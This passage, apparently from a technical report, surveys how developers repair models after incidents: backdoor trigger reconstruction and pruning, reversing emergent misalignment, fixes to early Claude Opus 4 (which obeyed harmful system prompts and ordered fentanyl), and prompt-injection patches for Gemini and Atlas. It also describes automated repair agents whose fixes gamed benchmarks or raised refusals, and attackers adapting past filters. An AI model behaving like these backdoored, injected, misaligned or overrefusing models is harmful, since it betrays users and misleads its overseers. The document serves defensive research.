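3. To find such a class, the software measures how far each pattern's size lies from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags unusually small patterns that score above 2.
4. The developer takes a clean tenth of the training data, adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, and leaves all the labels as they are.
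5. They fine-tune the model on this set for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data.

The researchers tested six models with backdoors. They had planted four themselves with BadNet, poisoning 10 to 20 percent of the training images with a white square. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from an attack that retunes particular neurons in a trained face recogniser without needing the original training data. All six backdoored models scored above 3 in the third step, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's real trigger before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, the last two columns show the results of fine-tuning with the real trigger and with no trigger.

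| Model | Unpatched | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

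For the four models with poisoned training data, the counterexamples were responsible for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. The same amount of fine-tuning on clean images alone left the backdoor working more than 93 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models. Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.5 to 92.9 percent, but fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered it slightly more, so the triggered images did not cause the drop.

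The search takes longer than the repair when there are many classes. It took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for the 1,283 people in YouTube Face, though stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours. The fine-tuning required between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of a full retraining run.

### When the reconstructed trigger is wrong

The search finds a pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. For the four BadNet models, the reconstruction appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square. For the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was far smaller. The mask values added up to 3,481 for Trojan Square's real trigger and 311 for its reconstruction.

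How much this matters depends on the repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes the neurons behind the backdoor and needs neither new labels nor further training. The software runs clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger through the model, then ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently they respond to the two sets. It sets the outputs of the highest-ranked neurons to zero until the trigger stops working.

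After 30 percent of the neurons were removed from the Trojan Square model, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1 percent of the time, while the attacker's real trigger worked 87.3 percent of the time. A developer who could test only with the reconstruction would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. Fine-tuning on counterexamples built from the same faulty reconstruction reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7 percent. Fine-tuning on clean images alone had reduced it to 10.9 percent, so much of the drop can't be credited to the counterexamples.

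On the traffic-sign model, where the trigger was reconstructed well, pruning 30 percent of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to almost zero and lowered accuracy by 5 points. The top 1 percent of neurons were enough to set off the backdoor, but removing only those did not stop it, because other neurons could also set it off. The results also depend on which layer is pruned. On YouTube Face, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, which are also used to recognize ordinary faces, and pruning there lowered accuracy from 97.6 to 81.4 percent. Pruning the last convolutional layer (an earlier layer that detects visual patterns) worked better. For all four BadNet models, it brought the attack success rate below 1 percent while removing at most 8 percent of the neurons and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Pruning is easy to try on a copy of the model, but the developer needs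 a trigger they can trust and may have to try several layers.

Attackers can also make the trigger harder to reconstruct or to notice:

- **More triggers.** With nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, one round of search and repair removed only one of them. Three rounds brought all nine below 5 percent.
- **A larger trigger.** On traffic signs, the third step stopped flagging the backdoor once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.
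- **More target classes.** With backdoors in more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, none of them stood out any longer. The search still found the right patterns, and when the attacker had targeted every class, patching every class lowered the average success rate to 2.8 percent.
- **A trigger without a fixed shape.** *Narcissus* (2022) presents a backdoor whose trigger is smeared across the whole image and reports that reconstructions of it tend to be inaccurate. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that a trigger can also be a change of style, which no fixed pattern of pixels describes.

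Later methods are designed to depend less on one good reconstruction of the trigger. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes several that train a generator to produce a range of possible triggers and then fine-tune the model on samples from it. Another later method, I-BAU, alternates for several rounds between reconstructing a trigger and training the model against it.

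The idea is difficult to carry over to a chatbot. Neural Cleanse checks a list of classes for one that is suspiciously easy to reach, but a chatbot can give any answer, and the developer may not know which one the attacker wanted. Its gradient-guided search also relies on changing the input by small amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words. If the developer knows the trigger, the repair step is simply to collect prompts that contain it and pair them with correct answers. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary post-training is a poor substitute when the trigger is unknown.

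### Reversing emergent misalignment

Some damage from bad data is far easier to reverse than a backdoor. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned it on wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 unrelated prompts.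 Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find by reading.

The repair was to fine-tune the misaligned model on correct data. The researchers took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 small training steps:

- With secure code, 0.1 percent of its answers were still misaligned, which came down to one ambiguous case.
- With correct health advice, which has nothing to do with the original fault, 0.5 percent were.

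The paper's sample counts disagree. Thirty-five steps at four samples each make 140 samples, but the text gives 120, and a summary table lists 200 for full suppression of the misalignment. All three counts are far smaller than the 6,000 samples that caused the misalignment. The developer also doesn't have to find or delete any bad data first.

The repair reduced every kind of misbehaviour on a broader set of tests, but after 180 steps some kinds were still above their original level. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Data from another field suppressed the general malicious behaviour but did less to correct the insecure coding that had caused it, so a developer who knows where the bad data came from should take the corrections from the same field.

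To find out why the damage spreads and why it is so easily undone, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of directions, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and looked for directions that had become more active. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the ordinary GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. GPT-4o had apparently learned to represent such characters in pretraining. Strengthening one of these representations was an easy way to fit the bad answers, but it also made the model behave like that character in other ways.

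This would explain the difference from a backdoor. A misaligned persona affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, so almost any correct answer in the training data counteracts it, whereas clean samples without the trigger do not counteract a backdoor. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that their result covers only this kind of misalignment and does not mean that light fine-tuning corrects every bad behaviour.

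The repair probably does not remove the persona either. The direction also exists in the healthy GPT-4o, where it is only weakly active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar directions in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single direction made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases, and weakening one returned misaligned models almost to normal. A later batch of bad data could presumably strengthen the same direction again, so a developer should repeat the misalignment tests after any further training.

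Monitoring the toxic persona direction may give earlier warning of misalignment. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment became visible once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The direction was already more active at 5 percent bad data, when the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

The form of the data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues traced the directions to web documents about themes such as villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. An investigator looking for the cause of such a fault might therefore check the instruction data before the web text.

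Harmless-looking repair data can have side effects. In preliminary tests, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on benign human-written text, and after five to ten steps it became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned. The correct answers that worked so well in the repair were written by GPT-4o itself.

### A developer's own case: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report published with the model in May 2025, describes two faults that the company traced at least partly to training data. Both were found before release, so neither was a security incident, but they show how a developer responds to such a fault in a very expensive model.

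An early version of the model sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's own research. It mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company, and reminded itself to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic had published the transcripts of those experiments, and about 150,000 of them had ended up in the pretraining data by mistake, without the instructions that explained the fiction. The model learned to fill in the missing instructions itself. Anthropic thinks the large number of transcripts contributed, along with their distinctive format, which resembled the one it uses later in training.

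Anthropic trained on counterexamples rather than deleting the transcripts and repeating the pretraining, which would have been more thorough. It paired the prompts from the research paper with responses based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. Any developer who still has a model from before the bad data can easily get correct answers this way. The repair removed the behaviour "largely—but not completely". Anthropic also ran small experiments to look for wider effects of the transcripts, and it considers such effects very unlikely.

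Anthropic still could not rely on the tests connected with that paper, because the model had seen the material. It has begun to put canary strings in the transcripts it publishes, which are distinctive codes that developers can filter for to keep the files out of future training data.

The other fault came from missing data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts. When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts.

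Anthropic restored the omitted dataset, but it does not believe that the omission was the only cause, and it needed several changes to its fine-tuning methods. The final model very rarely obeyed such prompts. When it did, the user had usually also written the beginning of the model's answer, often on every turn.

### How far new data goes on its own

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more directly how much of a repair comes from the data and how much from the way the model trains on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that search for ways to correct a model's bad behaviour. Each agent proposes a method, trains a small open model with it for about half an hour, receives a score, and tries again. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, yielding to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, giving in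 to a user's false belief). The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

Most of these methods changed both the data and the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The new data was easy to obtain. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94 percent used examples built from templates, 88 percent used public datasets, and 74 percent used the model's own outputs. The researchers had forbidden the agents to copy answers from a stronger model. Just over half of the methods used matched pairs, which are examples that differ only in the feature the model should respond to. The winning method against deception, for example,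 paired questions containing a true statement with the same questions containing a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true and not just to the presence of added text. Methods with larger datasets did not score better. The median size was about 300 samples for social bias and 1,490 for prompt injection.

To separate data from objective, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with restrictions. The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the best method closed:

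| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Data only, any kind, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Data only, unaltered public datasets, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, plus a term that compares the model's output probabilities with those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

On this fault, changing the data did little until the agents could also change the objective. The researchers ran each search once, on one model with 2 billion parameters. The score is also a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a benchmark that does not improve pulls it towards zero. Both data-only searches did well on one benchmark but barely improved another.

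A test on a much stronger model suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues had an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent could only create training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which went through the full training, scored 72 percent.

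This is the closest thing to a pure data patch on a frontier model, and the result is impressive for so few examples. But the score came from Petri, an automated audit that tests the model over several turns, and the agent had optimised for that same audit. The score also covered only those ten faults. The early version had already had some supervised training on alignment, so the new examples may have strengthened something that it had partly learned and that the small model in the sycophancy test perhaps had not. The researchers did not test whether any of their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

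The agents also produced repairs that improved the test score more than they fixed the fault. When Chen and colleagues scored them on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent, meaning the model got worse on the last. Pruning against a faulty reconstruction of a trigger has the same problem. The developer needs several independent examples of the fault and should keep some of them out of the repair data.

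A model could also score well by refusing more often. In a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best rejected version scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too often.

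## Adding attack examples after an exploit

A developer can also use counterexamples when the training data is incomplete but contains nothing to delete or relabel, as after the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. In this method, called adversarial training, the developer collects examples of the attack, pairs each one with the response the model should have given, and trains the model on the pairs.

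### Training against the worst case

The theory comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out the usual objective, which has one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) in D of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

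- θ stands for the model's weights.
- x is a training input, y is its right answer, and D is the training data.
- δ is the change that the attacker makes to x.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255.
- L is the loss.

The inner maximum finds the most damaging change that S allows. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on examples changed this way. Without δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

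A simple classifier shows why small changes can do damage. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker can change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one by the full amount shifts the total by only 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 in the harmful direction shifts it by 0.96, which could easily put the image in another class.

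The worst δ for this classifier follows directly from the signs of the weights, but for a deep network the training program has to search for it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used 30 search steps for every batch of images. In each step, the program computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, changed the pixel values slightly, and limited each pixel's total change to 16 on a scale of 256. After the 30 steps, it updated the weights using only the altered images. Training therefore took about 30 times as much computation as usual. One of the networks needed 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

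The program repeats the search for attacks at every update, so the attacks change as the model changes. A developer who trains on a fixed set of attacks does not repeat the search.

### The accuracy cost

As an example of the drawbacks of patching, Lohn and Hoffman cite a network by Xie and colleagues that won a 2018 competition for defended image classifiers. According to the CSET brief, the patch reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 79 to 62 percent and required additional training on more than a billion images, yet attacks still worked more than half the time.

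The billion images are presumably altered copies, since the dataset had only 1.28 million photographs. With 110 passes through the data and 30 search steps per image, the program would have produced about 4.2 billion. The attack figure fits the 42.6 percent accuracy that Xie and colleagues report under their strongest attack. But a network with 62 percent accuracy already gets 38 images in 100 wrong without an attack. If both figures describe the same network, the attack changed the outcome for about 19 more, or three in ten of those it would otherwise have classified correctly.

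The defence was also a large improvement for its time, keeping 55.7 percent accuracy under a weaker attack, compared with 27.9 percent for the previous best. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, since the same network without the new noise-removing layers reached 52.5 percent.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in 186 adversarially trained classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. It compared each one with an ordinary model of the same design or, where no figure existed, a similar one. The table shows averages.

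| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Models | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The accuracy loss on ImageNet was 8.5 points, half the 17 points in the CSET brief, but these models only had to withstand changes about a quarter as large. The true loss may be somewhat higher, because Bunzel took some of the ordinary ImageNet models from an older training recipe when a better one existed. On CIFAR-100, the loss was 14.0 points for the ten models with an exact match.

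The best models do better than these averages. In April 2026, the top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, which catalogues these classifiers, was a 2024 model with 93.7 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 73.7 percent under attack. An attacker could still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would normally get right.

These results also apply only to the changes in S, so a developer who hardens a classifier against faint noise learns little about its resistance to other changes, such as rotating the image. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises a test of 16 robust models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

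### The repair cycle for a language model

It is much harder to define S for text. An attacker can write anything, at any length, and a harmless email may differ from a malicious one by a single sentence. Developers therefore train on a sample of attacks, usually in a cycle like this:

1. Collect the attack. The developer saves the input, the model's output, and any documents or tools involved.
2. Generate variants with other wording, targets and settings, so that the model does not just learn to recognise one text.
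3. Pair each variant with a correct response. If someone has hidden an instruction in an email that the user wants summarised, the correct response is a summary. A refusal would leave the user without an answer to a legitimate request.
4. Mix these pairs with ordinary data, including harmless inputs that resemble the attack, such as a news article about hacked chatbots.
5. Update the model, or a separate filter that screens its inputs.
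6. Test the result on variants kept out of training, on ordinary tasks, and on new attacks designed for the updated system. Any attack that succeeds goes back to step 1.

### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a small number of examples of an attack. They studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. They gave the defender between one and 25 successful examples from each of six known families of jailbreak. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then wrote up to 1,000 variants per family by summarising the strategy in an example and applying it to a different harmful request.

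The researchers used the examples and variants in five ways, none of which changed the main model's weights:

- They fine-tuned a filter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, to recognise the attacks.
- They had another language model write text patterns for blocking them.
- They trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
- They showed the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
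- They added a reminder to the end of users' prompts.

The tests used GPT-4o and two small open models behind the filter. One test combined new harmful requests with the same jailbreaks. A harder one modified each jailbreak in a way the defender had not seen.

Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example per family, it reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6 percent on the familiar jailbreaks and 93.6 percent on the modified ones. The text patterns also reduced the success rate of familiar jailbreaks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on modified ones than the fine-tuned filter did.

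The generated variants were essential to this result. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time across both tests. With the full set of variants, the rate was about 1.3 percent. The quality of the variants mattered less, since using the strongest model to write them instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40 percent. Some variants did not follow the original strategy properly.

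The experiment leaves out some difficulties of a real incident. The researchers assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. They point out that a quick repair is little help if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. They had also chosen the modified jailbreaks in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the repaired filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might be able to design new attacks that evade it.

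### Patching a filter or the model

Fine-tuning the filter is also a data patch, and is usually faster. Peng and colleagues trained a small add-on to the filter in one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless. The main model stayed the same, so the developer would not have to repeat all its ordinary tests. The filter has to run on every request, which adds some cost and delay. A patch to the main model takes longer to train and test but doesn't make each answer more expensive.

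Wrongful refusals are easier to control with a filter, because the developer can change the score at which it blocks an input. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues set this threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training set as before. On a separate sample of real ChatGPT queries, wrongful refusals rose only slightly. The increase may be somewhat larger on other queries, because the harmless prompts used for fine-tuning came from the same collection as this sample.

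Even a low error rate affects many people in a large service. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless documents and the service reads a million a day, it will block 10,000 of them. At that error rate, a filter that Google tested on an earlier version of its Gemini model still let more than 90 percent of the best attacks through. (That filter looked for unusual text and had not been trained on attacks.)

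Filters trained on known attacks have a similar weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial or research filters against an automated attacker that could see each filter's decisions and confidence scores. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three filters and 71 percent against the fourth. Many of the successful inputs looked like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate ones. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they are easy to install.

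A filter that sees only the incoming text may also lack information about what the user wanted. The same sentence can be a proper instruction when the user writes it and an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. Google gives this as a reason for training the model itself, since the underlying fault is that the model fails to distinguish the user's instructions from the content it reads.

### Google's patch for Gemini

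*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore prompt injections hidden in emails and other content it reads for a user. The main tests used attacks meant to make the model send private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker.

To build the repair data, Google's team first wrote a wide range of realistic conversations involving different tools and kinds of private data. They then used automated attack programs to generate many thousands of successful injections. To get correct responses, they ran the model again with a warning in its prompt not to reveal private information. They used a second model to help discard any response that still followed the attacker's instructions, which left responses that did what the user had asked. Because the model had written these responses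 itself, they were close to its normal output, so training on them was less likely to make it worse at other tasks. The team fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

The table shows the attack success rates of three programs that searched for injections against each model. Neither model had any outside defences. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

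| Tool | Model | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent. Some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool, but the best attack on it was nearly as successful as before. The comparison is also between two generations of Gemini, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new data. Shi and colleagues suspect that the patch would have looked better on an equally capable model, because models that follow instructions well can be easier to attack.

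A simpler test had given a much better result. The team gave both models 1,799 prompts containing injections built for Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model and 18 percent on the new one, even though the prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there.

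Google reported that the patch had no noticeable effect on Gemini's general abilities. At launch, the model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models. This is a better outcome than for most image classifiers. One likely reason is that the attack examples were a small part of a very large training mix, whereas Xie and colleagues trained only on altered images. But Gemini also remained much easier to attack, so the two results do not show that language models lose less general ability for the same gain in robustness.

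In one case, a plain warning in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, worked better than the patch. In the calendar test, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 percent. With the warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2 percent. The warning has its own drawback, because a user may want the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against attacks that involve several actions in a row.

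### OpenAI's patch for Atlas

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that can read web pages and emails, click, and type on the user's behalf. Soon after the browser launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several users had posted examples of successful prompt injections.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update released that December. The company had trained a language model to look for injections. The model could test an injection in a simulator, read the browser agent's reasoning and actions, revise the injection, and try again. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

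OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, and the company trained the Atlas agent against them. It then deployed the retrained model to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI found these attacks without an outside report, but it says the same process can also use attacks seen in the wild.

This resembles a software patch more than most repairs in the research literature do. OpenAI found a vulnerability, changed the training data, and replaced the model for everyone. But it gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risk "a feature not a bug".

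OpenAI's process is also closer to the original objective than training on a fixed collection of attacks is. The company says it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. The attacker's search therefore serves as the inner maximum, though it covers only the kinds of attack the attacker can generate.

### Attackers who adapt to the patch

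Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, attackers who knew or could learn about each defence adjusted their attacks to it and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

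Three of the defences trained the model on attack examples. Against one of them, a fixed set of known injections succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the success rate rose to 96 percent when the attackers adapted. The other two defences failed completely in these tests. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed. Only training that searched for new attacks as it went along gave meaningful protection there, and only against the kinds of attack it had searched for.

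More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. As a group, they succeeded on every task in a selected set, while an automated attack succeeded on 69 percent. A developer who tests a patch only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

The study tested whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so it gave attackers generous computing budgets. A patch that makes attacks slower or more expensive could still be worthwhile, but Google's results give only limited evidence that this one did. It lowered the success rates of all three attack programs, though it did not consistently make the search longer. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5. An attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop.

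How far a patch generalises therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker responds to it. A patch can protect against the original attack in new settings, as with Gemini's unfamiliar tools, and against modest variations, as in Rapid Response, so it is useful against people who copy a published exploit. A fixed set of examples offers little protection against someone who studies the patched model and designs a new attack, and it is hard to say how much a continuous process like OpenAI's adds.

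If one successful attack could do serious harm, the developer also has to limit what the model can do. Atlas, for example, asks the user to confirm some important actions, such as sending an email, and can run its agent without access to the user's accounts. Shi and colleagues recommend combining a trained model with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component.

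## Private or unlawful data in the training set

A model can leak somebody's phone number or password even if nobody tampered with its training data. The fault is that the model can reproduce an accurate sample. Deleting that sample and retraining removes its influence, as with poisoned data, but can make other people's data easier to extract.

### How a model memorises a sample

A language model has probably seen the capital of France in thousands of documents, but it may have learned a private person's phone number from a single web page. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a measure of this difference for classifiers:

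mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S gives xᵢ the label yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without sample i gives xᵢ the label yᵢ]

S is the dataset, xᵢ is the input of sample i, and yᵢ is its label. The probabilities cover the random choices in training. With invented numbers, suppose that a developer trains 100 classifiers with each of these photographs and 100 without it:

| Photograph | Models giving its label, trained with it | Models giving its label, trained without it | Score |
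|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat, labelled "cat" | 99 | 97 | 0.02 |
| Hairless cat, labelled "cat" | 95 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Cat labelled "chair" by mistake | 90 | 1 | 0.89 |

Feldman counts a label as memorised if its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. The tabby's label scores far below that, but the hairless cat's label scores above it because most of the models get that picture right only if they have trained on it.

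Feldman argues that preventing memorisation would make models less accurate, because real data has a "long tail" of rare cases. The only hairless cat in a dataset, for example, might represent a type that will appear again, in which case memorising it helps, or it might be an anomaly that never recurs. One example isn't enough to tell which it is, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both kinds.

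He calculates this for 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the samples are then the only sample of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a training method that fails to fit those single samples adds about 7 percentage points to it.

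Differential privacy limits how much any one sample can change the model, so it prevents the model from memorising individual samples. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment on photographed house numbers in which it lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. Differential privacy changes the training algorithm rather than the data, so a developer has to use it before the incident or retrain the model with it.

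A language model generates text one token at a time, and training on a page makes each token on it more likely to follow the tokens before it. Suppose a password consists of ten tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent, it completes the password about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent, it does so about once in three attempts. A moderate increase in each token's probability can therefore make a leak much more likely.

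### Revoking a leaked password

People sometimes accidentally publish passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another company's service) on web pages, and web crawlers copy them. If a model has memorised such a key, changing the model usually shouldn't be the first step.

The owner of a leaked key can revoke it and issue a new one. The model may still output the old key, but it no longer gives access to anything. Revoking the key also disables every other copy, including those in archived crawls and in models that other companies have trained. Retraining repairs only one model and leaves the key valid for anyone who finds it on the original page.

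When a training set contains an access key, the sensible order is to revoke the key, check whether anyone has used it, and then remove it from the dataset before the next training run. A model developer usually cannot revoke the key alone, because only the account's owner or the company that issued the key can do so. With thousands of keys, contacting the issuing companies is probably quicker than contacting the individual owners.

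Revoking a key does not undo damage an intruder has already done. A programming model may also still write keys directly into code because many of its training examples do. A data patch could correct this by replacing those examples with code that reads the key from a separate, protected store. No one can revoke a medical diagnosis or a date of birth, so incidents involving such data require repairing the model or its outputs.

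### Deduplication

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. That figure would be consistent with a rate that grows with the cube of the number of copies. If so, deleting half the copies would reduce the rate to an eighth.

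A developer can therefore lower the risk by removing repeated text, without knowing which passages are private. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, did this in two ways:

- **Exact matching.** The software sorts the dataset in much the same way as OLMoTrace, so that identical passages end up next to each other. If two documents share at least 50 tokens word for word, it removes the passage from one of them.
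- **Near matching.** The software breaks each document into overlapping five-token pieces and looks for pairs of documents that share most of their pieces. If the documents in a pair are more than 80 percent similar, it treats them as duplicates and removes the extra ones.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" applies exact matching and near matching to C4, a dataset of 360 million web documents that its creators had already deduplicated in a simpler way. One 61-word passage about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. Exact matching removed about 7 percent of the tokens, and near matching removed about 3 percent of the documents.

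Lee and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token string that also appeared in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
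| Exact duplicates removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass through the training data and by a factor of 6 to 9 after two. A second pass shows the model every passage again, which may undo part of the benefit. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a smaller model reproduced training text.

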